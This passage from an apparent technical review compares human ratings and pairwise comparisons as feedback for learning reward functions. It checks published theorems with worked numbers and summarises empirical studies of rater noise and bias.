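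3. Note that the observed difference has a standard error of about $2\sqrt{V/n}$ if the variance of both replies' ratings is close to $V$. The learner therefore has a fixed chance of choosing wrongly, about 31% for normal noise and $C=1$.
4. Multiply that chance by the loss, $\Delta$.

If the lower reward is 0, the second step holds for every increasing curve, with $C=1$, but the third step still requires the noise to be large near zero.

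### An example that learns at the normal rate

To illustrate the theorem, Ji and colleagues return to their $r^2$ example, in which a rating is

$$\tilde r=r^2+r^2\,\varepsilon\lvert\varepsilon\rvert,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of a rating is $3r^4\sigma^4$. They set the rewards at $1/2$ and $1/2+\sigma/n^{1/4}$ and conclude that the learner has a constant chance of picking the worse reply, however large $n$ is.

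We can check this with $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so the average ratings are 0.25 and 0.36, a difference of 0.11. With 5,000 ratings of each reply, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(0.5^4+0.6^4)}{5{,}000}}\approx0.011.$$

The better reply leads by about ten standard errors, so the chance of picking the wrong one is below $10^{-20}$. More data lowers that chance further, although the gap in true reward shrinks.

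| Total ratings $n$ | Gap in true reward | Gap in average rating | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.416 | 0.174 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.0107 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0326 | 0.00092 | 35 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.000088 | 114 |

The mistake is in the second step of the argument. The curve $r^2$ isn't flat around $1/2$, so a reward gap of $\Delta$ there becomes a rating gap of $\Delta+\Delta^2$, but the argument works only if the rating gap is of order $\Delta^2$. The third condition would guarantee a gap of that order, but $r^2$ doesn't meet it. For rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the rating gap is 0.11, which is 11 times $\bar h(0.1)=0.01$.

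The example still fails if we move the two rewards down to the flat end of the curve. The noise is proportional to $r^2$, so a reply with a true reward of 0 always gets a rating of exactly 0, and a few ratings are enough to distinguish it from a better one. Replies are hardest to tell apart at the top, where the noise is largest. With $\sigma=1$, distinguishing rewards of 0.9 and 1 takes about 370 ratings of each reply. The curve is steep there, so the loss in this example shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

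The third condition creates a wider problem for the theorem. Divide the range from 0 to the maximum reward $R$ into $N$ equal steps of length $t=R/N$. If the condition holds, each step raises the average rating by at most $C\,\bar h(t)$. Together, the steps raise it from 0 to $\bar h(R)$, so $NC\,\bar h(t)\ge\bar h(R)$, or

$$\bar h(t)\ge\frac{\bar h(R)}{CR}\,t.$$

A curve that meets the condition must therefore rise from zero at least as fast as some straight line. The theorem's bound then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The matching condition on $\bar h^{-1}$ extends this to the rest of the scale. Under the paper's assumptions, bias can multiply the number of ratings needed by a large constant, but it can't change the rate.

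Ji and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss in their example for an LCB rule whose penalty accounts for the noise. The bound shrinks like $1/n^{1/4}$, which they present as further evidence that the bias slows learning. The bound is valid, but an upper bound can't show that the loss is large. For two equally covered replies, $\sigma=1$, 10,000 ratings and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 1.47, although the loss can never exceed 1. It falls below 0.1 only at about 310 million ratings. The proof replaces $\sqrt a-\sqrt b$ with $\sqrt{a-b}$, which is much larger when $b$, the average rating of the worse reply, is well above zero.

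The computer science bibliography dblp lists Ji and colleagues' work only as a 2023 preprint, and there appears to be no corrected version.

### Noise that stays large where the curve is flat

The slow rate occurs when the curve has a flat stretch, anywhere on the scale, and the noise doesn't shrink there, as in the case with a constant standard deviation of 0.5. For example, if the average rating is $1-(1-r)^2$, the curve is steep at the bottom and flat at the top. Replies worth 0.9 and 1 then have average ratings of 0.99 and 1, and with the same constant noise it again takes about 13,500 ratings of each to tell them apart. The formula $\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$ doesn't account for this because it covers only reward gaps that start at zero. It should be replaced by the largest reward gap, anywhere on the scale, that the curve maps to a rating gap of about $\sqrt{V/n}$.

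Ratings that bunch together near the top of the scale are a familiar problem in speech research. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), which proposes a listening test for the best speech systems, cites earlier work that found this bunching in ratings of audio quality.

On a bounded scale, however, the noise often shrinks at the ends too. Suppose a reply worth $r$ gets a thumbs up from a share $1-(1-r)^2$ of users. A reply worth 1 then never gets a thumbs down, while a reply worth 0.9 gets one 1% of the time. About 300 ratings of the worse reply give a 95% chance of at least one thumbs down, which is enough to show that it is worth less than 1. The learner therefore needs far fewer than 13,500 ratings, and its loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

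But if 5% of presses in each direction are accidental, the recorded shares are 94.1% and 95%, and the learner needs about 3,400 ratings of each reply. The ratings then stay noisy even as replies approach perfection, so the slow rate applies again.

A flat stretch in the middle of a thumbs scale is worse, because the noise is largest there. Suppose the share of thumbs up is $\tfrac12+4(r-\tfrac12)^3$, so that users split almost evenly on middling replies. Replies worth 0.5 and 0.6 get 50% and 50.4% thumbs up, and separating them takes about 85,000 ratings of each. The rating gap grows with the cube of the reward gap, and the rate falls to $1/n^{1/6}$.

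### Why a correction afterwards doesn't help

An operator who knows that average ratings equal $r^2$ might take square roots to recover the true rewards. This widens the gap between average ratings of 0 and 0.01 to 0.1, but it also enlarges the errors in those averages. Because the square root is an increasing function, the reply with the higher average rating still has the higher estimated reward after the correction.

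More elaborate methods face the same limit. Consider two possible worlds, one in which reply A is worth 0.1 and reply B is worth 0, and one in which the values are swapped. In both worlds, people give the two replies almost the same scores, so the ratings carry little information about which is better. The learner has 135 ratings of each reply, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. Comparing the two averages is the best possible test here, and it's wrong 43% of the time. Any other rule based on the same ratings, including a reward model of any size, must be wrong at least that often in one of the two worlds.

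Correcting the bias is still useful when improving a policy on some prompts makes it worse on others, because the sizes of the reward gaps then matter. But correction requires enough ratings to estimate those sizes.

A fitted model can also add errors. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) tested automatic measures of synthetic speech, including two models that predict human ratings. The strongest systems' scores fell within about 2% of each other, so a model's bias could be as large as the real differences between systems. The rank correlation between the predicted and human orderings of systems was 0.46 for one predictor and 0.25 for the other. The human ratings did contain an ordering, so the predictors added error beyond the limits of the ratings themselves.

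*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) describes a field experiment on an online market for freelance work that compared changing the question with changing the scores afterwards. For 90 days, the market added an optional question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions. On a scale from 0 to 5, 80.6% of the answers were 5, while on scales with verbal labels such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", at most 35.8% were in the top category.

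The researchers then estimated how fast each scale would put freelancers in the right order. All the verbal scales were faster than the numeric one. Searching afterward for the best number to assign to each answer helped much less than changing the labels. Their measure of a freelancer's quality was rough, since it came from about three ratings on the other scales, most of which were verbal. But rehiring decisions support the same conclusion. Clients who gave the top label on the scale that compared freelancers with others they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire the freelancer, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a 5 on the numeric scale.

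### Collecting ratings that separate the replies

The most direct remedy is to ask a question whose ratings change more with quality in the range the operator cares about. Suppose two excellent replies get a thumbs up from 97% and 98% of users. Telling them apart takes about 1,300 ratings of each. If the operator instead asks "Is this one of the best answers you've had?", and 30% of users say yes for one reply and 40% for the other, about 120 ratings of each are enough.

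The harder question would not help tell bad replies apart, because they would all get close to 0% positive answers. The share of positive answers can only rise from 0% to 100%, so making one part of the curve steeper leaves less of a rise for the rest. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, work out the best shape for different goals. For example, a platform that mainly wants to find its worst sellers should choose a question that buyers answer positively at least 80% of the time for every seller in the better half.

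The best shape also depends on the noise. Garg and Johari consider three items, where the best gets 50% positive ratings and the worst gets 10%. If the middle item gets 49%, distinguishing it from the best takes about 13,500 ratings of each, by the normal approximation. The best value for the middle item is about 28%, slightly below the halfway point of 30%, because ratings vary less near 10% than near 50%.

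Finer scales and anchors work similarly. An anchor is an example of known quality that raters judge alongside the real items or see beforehand, so that a 4 means roughly the same to everyone. *MUSHRA-1S* lists anchors, reference recordings, listener training and longer continuous scales among the recommended remedies for speech ratings. Another remedy is to rate every system on a simple scale first and give only the best ones a more sensitive test. Extra levels on a scale help only if raters can perceive the differences between items.

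All of these remedies require new ratings. With a fixed log, the operator can still pool ratings across similar actions. In a linear model, ratings of other actions also help to estimate the score of an action with features $x$. A calculation in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) shows how much. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the estimated score has variance

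$$\sigma^2\,x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x,$$

where each row of $X$ contains the features of one rated action.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 prompts, each with a plain reply worth 0.1 and a technical reply worth 0, under the $r^2$ curve and the constant noise from before. Comparing the replies separately for each prompt takes about 13,500 ratings of each reply. A model with one score for all plain replies and one for all technical replies needs about 13,500 ratings of each type in total, or about 14 per reply. The curve is still as flat, but the model averages the noise across all 1,000 prompts. If the technical reply is actually better on 100 of the prompts, the pooled model will choose the wrong reply for all 100.

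## Comparisons in place of ratings

An operator who can still decide what to collect might ask people to choose between two replies instead of scoring each one. Ji and colleagues argue that this avoids the two problems they attribute to ratings, which are that the cautious learner fails and that learning is slow when ratings are biased. They support this argument with a convergence guarantee for comparisons and the assumption that people compare without bias.

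### From choices to a cautious policy

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who sees actions $a^0$ and $a^1$ in context $s$ chooses $a^1$ with probability

$$P(a^1\text{ chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s,a^1)-r(s,a^0))}}.$$

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. The older Thurstone model gives similar numbers. It adds normally distributed noise to the difference in rewards, and the sign of the result determines which reply the person chooses.

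Rewards are usually fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This method has the same weakness as averaging ratings. Suppose people compared A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once, and the person making that one comparison chose C as a joke. A higher reward for C makes this choice more probable, so the fit puts C as far above B as the permitted range allows. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that there is a problem with four actions in which a policy that chooses the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons above one.

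Their remedy is pessimistic maximum likelihood, which works as follows:

1. Fit rewards $\tilde r$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function $f$ whose gaps on the logged pairs are close to the fitted gaps, meaning that
$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\bigl(f(s_i,a_i^1)-f(s_i,a_i^0)\bigr)-\bigl(\tilde r(s_i,a_i^1)-\tilde r(s_i,a_i^0)\bigr)\Bigr]^2\le b^2.$$
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these functions gives it.
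4. Choose the policy with the highest such worst case.

Suppose rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1 and the fit puts A 0.2 above B. When replies are nearly equal, the standard error of a gap after $n$ comparisons is about $2/\sqrt n$, so allowing two standard errors gives $b=4/\sqrt n$. The gap between A and B can be off by at most $4/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.13$, so A is better than B by at least 0.07. The gap between C and B can be off by 4, which is more than the whole scale, so C may be the worst reply, and the rule chooses A.

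The calculation measured every reply relative to B because comparisons only show how much better or worse one reply is than another. Zhu and colleagues also include a reference point in their method, and they suggest using the most common action in the data for it.

### A guarantee with an enormous constant

Ji and colleagues restate the guarantee for a table of $S$ contexts and $A$ actions with rewards between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality is at most

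$$c_0\,C^\dagger R\left(\sqrt{\frac{SA+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}+\sqrt{\frac{S^2A^2\log(n/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R\sqrt{SA}}+e^{-R\sqrt{SA}}}.$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant and $C^\dagger$ measures how well the logged comparisons determine the best policy's reward. The bound shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for well-behaved ratings.

However, $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the square root of the table's size. The calculation below uses $R=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and, generously, $c_0C^\dagger=1$.

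| Context-action pairs | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons needed to bring the first term below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 | 630 |
| 25 | 150 | 630,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 50 billion |
| 400 | 490 million | about $10^{20}$ |

For 100 pairs, such as ten prompts with ten replies each, the bound on suboptimality is about 224 after a million comparisons. Suboptimality can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative here.

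Nearly all of this comes from the method of proof. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all the gaps in reward that the proof allows. Where the slope is small, the share of people who choose the better reply hardly changes with the gap, so their choices carry little information about its size. Zhu and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the list of rewards. A list of 100 rewards of up to 1 can have a length of 10, so the proof allows a gap of 10 between two replies, although no real gap exceeds 1.

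A tighter argument limits each reward separately. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, do this for $d$ items with rewards between $-B$ and $B$. They prove that the expected squared error in the fitted gaps, averaged over the comparisons, is at most

$$1.37\,\bigl(e^{B}+e^{-B}\bigr)^4\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

The square of the bracket takes the place of $1/\gamma$. For $B=1$ it is 9.5 regardless of the number of items, so 100 pairs need about 9,300 comparisons to bring the first term below 1, instead of 50 billion. A confidence set requires a bound that holds with high probability, not only on average. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives such a bound, which also limits each reward separately.

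The second term of Ji and colleagues' bound still requires about 150,000 comparisons. They add this term because they measure coverage by each pair's probability of entering the log. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage in the log itself, so their original bound has no such term.

The bound still grows exponentially with the largest possible gap, which reflects a real difficulty. Suppose people compare two excellent replies only with a terrible one, and both have rewards 10 higher than it does. Each loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, so in a log of a few thousand, both will usually win every time, and the log will contain almost no information about which excellent reply is better. Comparing them with each other would solve the problem.

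The restated bound has another problem when there is more than one prompt. Suppose one prompt makes up 60% of requests and another 40%, with equally many replies to each. People only compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices would be the same if every reply to the first prompt were worth 0.1 more and every reply to the second 0.1 less. This change raises the best policy's average reward by 0.02 but leaves the difference in reward between any two compared replies the same. $C^\dagger$ therefore includes $0.02^2$ divided by zero, and is infinite unless all prompts are equally common. Zhu and colleagues' reference point removes the problem, because shifting the rewards of all replies to a prompt also shifts the reward of the reference reply.

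With these repairs, the $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee is useful for small tables. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. They say the algorithm may not be directly usable for neural networks, and suggest substituting the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

### The argument against ratings

Ji and colleagues set this guarantee against their two negative results for ratings. The contrast is weaker than it looks.

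The cautious learner failed on a problem with $n^2$ replies for $n$ ratings, and the guarantee for comparisons is no help there either. For 10,000 comparisons and 100 million replies, the first term of the bound is about 950 even with the tighter constant, and the bound grows with $n$. Ji and colleagues therefore haven't shown that comparisons succeed where ratings fail. The slow rate of $1/n^{1/4}$ can't occur under the conditions they place on rating bias.

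Ji and colleagues also model the people in the two formats differently. Their raters have a distorted view of the rewards, while the people who compare replies choose according to the true rewards. They note this difference themselves and ask whether the advantage of comparisons comes mostly from the modelling.

To find out, they give comparisons the same bias as ratings, so the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two actions' average ratings. With average ratings of $r^2$ and two replies worth 0.1 and 0, the better reply wins only 50.25% of comparisons, and identifying it with 95% probability takes about 108,000 comparisons. Without the bias, about 1,080 would be enough. The flat part of the curve therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about a hundred, as it does the number of ratings.

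### How many answers each format needs

Ji and colleagues compare ratings and comparisons for one prompt and two replies, with average ratings between 0 and 1. Each reply gets half of the ratings, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. By their theorem, the number of ratings needed is always less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons needed, so fewer ratings than comparisons would be needed whenever the variance is at most 4.

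The proof contains several slips. It undercounts the ratings by a factor of eight, partly because it counts only the ratings of one reply, and overcounts the comparisons by a factor of about two. It also gives the wrong limit for the ratio, since its own formulas give $\sigma^2/16$ for close replies.

A normal approximation gives the right answer quickly. Let $D$ be the gap between the two average ratings, and let $z$ be the number of standard errors we require, such as 1.645 for 95% reliability. With $N$ ratings in total, the standard error of the difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt N$. With $n$ comparisons, the better reply's expected share is about $\tfrac12+D/4$, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Therefore

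$$N=\frac{4z^2\sigma^2}{D^2},\qquad n=\frac{4z^2}{D^2},\qquad \frac Nn=\sigma^2.$$

Ratings need fewer answers than comparisons when the variance of the ratings is below about 1, not 4. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so under these assumptions comparisons always need at least four times as many answers. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one star on a five-star scale, comparisons need 16 times as many.

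That result depends heavily on the scale. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of preferring one reply to another equal the difference in their rewards. People comparing the best possible reply with the worst, such as a perfect explanation with gibberish, would therefore choose correctly only 73% of the time. The theory does not require one unit of reward to equal one unit of log-odds.

If judges are sharper, so that the log-odds are $\lambda D$, the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of $\lambda^2$ and the ratio $N/n$ becomes $\lambda^2\sigma^2$. The two formats then require equal numbers of judgments when the ratings have a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$, or $4/\lambda$ stars.

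| Sharpness $\lambda$ | Correct choices, largest possible gap | Correct choices, gap of one star | Rating noise at which the formats tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 4 stars |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 2 stars |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 1 star |
| 10 | 99.995% | 92% | 0.4 stars |

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one star. An operator then needs 16 comparisons to replace one rating when $\lambda=1$, but about six ratings to replace one comparison when $\lambda=10$. Both figures come from the same theory, with the same bias in ratings and comparisons.

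Measuring effort by the number of answers also slightly favours comparisons, because each comparison requires a person to read two replies instead of one. If reading takes most of the time, the formats tie at a rating noise $\sqrt2$ times as high.

Ji and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their theorem. They reason that, since comparisons work well in practice, people probably compare with less bias and uncertainty than they rate. Less bias may be the explanation, but the table shows that comparisons could also do better with the same bias, if people are good at telling two replies apart but inconsistent when they give scores.

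### Noise per answer

Shah and colleagues show that, with more than two replies, the choice between ratings and comparisons mostly doesn't depend on the number of replies or the size of the budget. In their model, a rating equals an item's quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison follows the Thurstone model, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_o$ on the gap between the two items' qualities. The operator collects either $n$ ratings spread evenly over $d$ items or $n$ comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs.

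For ratings, the expected squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove in the 2014 paper that the best achievable error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ depends only on the range of qualities and the noise. Both formats have the same factor $d/n$. An operator with twice as many items needs twice as many answers in either format, so the better format for a small project is also the better one for a large project.

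The theorem shows that a threshold exists but bounds it only loosely. For qualities between −1 and 1 and $\sigma_o=1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.022. Comparisons are then certain to be better if a rating is more than 100 times as noisy as a comparison, and ratings are certain to be better if a rating has less than 0.4% of a comparison's noise. Most real cases probably lie between these bounds.

When the items are close in quality, we can calculate the threshold with the same normal approximation as before. Comparisons give the smaller error if

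$$\sigma_o<\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{4}{\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{d-1}}.$$

For two items, a comparison can therefore have up to 1.60 times the noise of a rating. The limit is 1.19 for ten items and 1.13 for a very large number. Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which the operator collects a few answers in each format on items of known quality, estimates the noise and then picks a format.

Unlike ratings, comparisons also require someone to choose pairs. Suppose an operator has ten nearly equal replies and a budget of 900 comparisons. The operator could use a chain, where people compare the first reply with the second, the second with the third, and so on, with 100 comparisons per link. To estimate the gap between the first and last replies, the learner then has to add up nine uncertain gaps. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs makes the variance of that estimate nine times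 smaller. For $d$ replies and $n$ comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error grows at least like $d^3/n$ for a chain in the worst case, but only like $d^2/n$ when people compare all pairs equally often.

Asking people to rank several replies at once is another way to get more information from each task. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise results. Zhu and colleagues show that a learner can treat these as six separate comparisons and still find a good policy. With enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient, because the six results from one person aren't independent.

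### Can ratings simply become comparisons?

One objection to collecting comparisons is that ratings appear to contain the same information and more, since two ratings show both which item is higher and by how much. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measure. If a comparison were only the sign of the difference between two ratings, collecting comparisons instead of ratings would therefore discard information.

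Suppose each person rates both replies, and the difference between the two ratings has normal noise. When the replies' average ratings are close, a learner that keeps only the sign of each difference needs about 57% more people (a factor of $\pi/2$) to be as accurate as one that averages the differences.

Shah and colleagues respond that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. The inequality applies to comparisons that a computer derives from ratings, but a direct comparison is a new measurement with its own noise. When they asked people to judge the areas of circles, comparisons derived from numerical estimates were wrong 17% of the time, and direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time. For closely matched replies, direct comparisons beat pairs of ratings if their noise is less than about 80% of the noise in the difference between two ratings.

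An operator whose main concern is that some raters are stricter than others can have each person rate several replies to the same prompt. Each rater's strictness then cancels out, as it does in a comparison.

### When one curve doesn't fit every pair

So far, the learner has known the exact link function, the curve that turns a gap in reward into a probability of choice. In practice, its shape is unknown. The learner doesn't need it to rank two replies that people compare directly, because the better reply wins more than half the time under any increasing curve that gives equal replies an even chance.

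The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can matter for indirect comparisons. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and C beats D 99.2% of the time, but nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over D is $2\ln 9\approx4.39$ and C's lead is $\ln 124\approx4.82$, so C is better. In the Thurstone model, the leads are 2.56 and 2.41 standard deviations, so A is better. More comparisons of the same three pairs can't determine whether A or C is better.

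The curve may also differ from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models people who have limited time and notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of a choice are

$$\eta+\lambda\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference that a careful judge would see, $\lambda$ measures how much attention that difference gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as choosing the reply shown first. Both $\lambda$ and $\eta$ can vary between pairs. An even split may therefore mean that two replies are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people spot.

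Xing gives an example in which everyone is more likely to choose the better reply in each pair, but the fitted model still ranks the replies wrongly. Replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages take effort to notice. The numbers below are for one version of the example, in which each pair is compared equally often.

| Comparison | Share choosing the better reply | Log-odds |
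|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.4 |
| A against C | 60% | 0.4 |
| B against C | 88% | 2.0 |

The Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so the learner chooses B. When people compare every pair equally often, the model ranks replies by the sum of their win shares, which is 1.20 for A and 1.28 for B. B's total is higher because it beats C so often. More data would only make the learner choose B more reliably, and a confidence set around the fitted rewards does not prevent this.

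A learner that picked the reply that beats every other reply head to head would choose A. But it needs enough comparisons of each pair, and it fails when defaults are strong enough to make the worse reply win. Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, because for any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly.

Low attention is also expensive. To tell whether a difference is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, any method needs at least

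$$\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\lambda^2\delta^2}$$

comparisons. For $\delta=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the minimum is 4 when $\lambda=1$ and 324 when $\lambda=0.1$. Giving people more time or a list of facts to check could then be worth more than hiring a hundred times as many of them.

Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. If each model had a single reward, A's log-odds against C would equal A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C. In the table above, that sum is 2.4, but A's log-odds against C are 0.4. In the votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was inconsistent in this way, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant ($p=0.008$), but the misfit amounts to only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. It may also be unrelated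 to attention, since the votes combine many users and prompts, and mixing people with different tastes can create the same inconsistency.

### Collecting both

Ratings and comparisons of the same replies can be combined in one model, but this doesn't automatically make a mixed budget better. For two close replies, $N$ ratings and $n$ comparisons together give an estimate of the gap whose variance is the inverse of

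$$\frac{N}{4\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda^2 n}{4}.$$

Each answer adds a fixed amount to this sum. The best plan is therefore to spend everything on whichever format adds more per dollar.

Fageot and colleagues found much the same in a simulation with 100 items. When both formats took the same effort and items were chosen at random, ratings, comparisons and an even mixture of the two recovered the true scores about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

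Mixing ratings and comparisons helped a great deal when they changed the task so that the top items mattered most and a first round of ratings decided which items to compare. Each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, every answer was yes or no, and the model was given each item's group, out of five. With a budget of 100,000 units, ratings alone and comparisons alone each reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, while a mixture reached over 0.9.

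The split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget. Giving comparisons 10% means collecting 90,000 ratings and 1,250 comparisons. The cheap ratings are used to find the promising items, and the comparisons then go to pairs that the ratings can't separate well. The formula for two replies doesn't capture this benefit because it leaves no choice about which items to evaluate next.

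The size of the gain may not carry over to real data. A few simulated scores were extremely high, and the correlation weighted each item exponentially by its score, so a handful of items largely determined the result. The simulated people also answered according to the same model that the learner then fitted, and they were never strict, flattering or inattentive.

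## How reliable ratings and comparisons are in practice

Ji and colleagues suspect that people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. Studies that collected both on the same items support the claim about noise in some tasks but provide little evidence about bias.

### Translations judged singly and in pairs

In the 2018 translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 if all answers agree and 0 if they agree no more than random answers would.

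The students, who were fluent in German and English, judged machine translations of sentences from TED talks. They saw no reference translation, since users of a translation service wouldn't have one. A quarter of the translations came up twice, so the researchers could also check whether each student judged the same translation the same way both times.

| Format | Alpha between raters | Average alpha of raters with themselves |
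|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Agreement between raters was poor in both formats. An alpha of 0.23 means people disagreed only 23% less than chance would predict. Standardising each person's ratings, which corrects for differences in how people use the scale, raised agreement significantly. Neither the raw nor the standardised ratings differed significantly from the comparisons in agreement. Standardising therefore helped at least as much as switching to comparisons.

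People agreed with themselves more when they compared than when they rated, but this difference wasn't significant either ($p=0.16$). The test was weak because only 16 people rated and 14 compared. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of comparisons runs from about −0.05 to 0.26, so the true advantage could be large. A study would need about 55 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size.

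Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs of similar length whose similarity to the reference translation differed most, which probably made them easier to compare. Two outputs from the same modern language model would often be harder to tell apart.

Inconsistent raters lowered alpha more for ratings than for comparisons, while difficult items had the opposite effect. When the researchers kept only the most self-consistent people, alpha rose to 0.51 for standardised ratings (8 people left) and 0.39 for comparisons (5 people left). When they instead dropped the most disputed items, alpha rose to 0.32 for standardised ratings and 0.35 for comparisons. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data.

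The students' comments fit this pattern. Those who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad. Those who rated translations found it hard to weigh different kinds of error, or to score a long sentence with a few serious mistakes. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), the average score was 5.7 for comparing and 4.8 for rating.

Low agreement between individuals matters less if many people rate each item. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings as

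$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.28$, the average of 16 ratings has a reliability of 0.86. A log from a deployed product often has only one rating per reply, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.28.

### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers for items or to compare pairs of items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error.

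| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
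| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. The gap was widest for distances, where the order of people's numerical estimates was hardly better than chance. But the gaps were only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, the tasks most like judging a chatbot's replies. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between participants.

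The time savings are also smaller than they look, because the times cover a whole task rather than a single judgment. If each photograph appears once, ten photographs make only five pairs, so a comparison took 6.2 seconds and an age estimate took 7.0. Under the same assumption, comparing two taglines took about 50 seconds and scoring one took 34.

Converting scores into comparisons discards the size of the differences. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the items' values from the original answers in three tasks, using five randomly chosen people per format and repeating this 100 times. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. The last two columns below show the approximate share of pairs in the right order, calculated from their rank correlations.

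| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Right order, comparisons | Right order, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |

Scores gave slightly more accurate values for spelling mistakes, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks, and the order is enough for a learner that only has to find the best reply to each prompt.

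### Ratings of robot videos

In a more recent study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate short videos of simulated robots, each choosing their own scale. The tasks were for an arm to reach a target and stay there, and for a one-legged robot to hop forward without falling. Participants could add a level to their scale when they saw a clip better or worse than any before, and they could skip clips they were unsure about.

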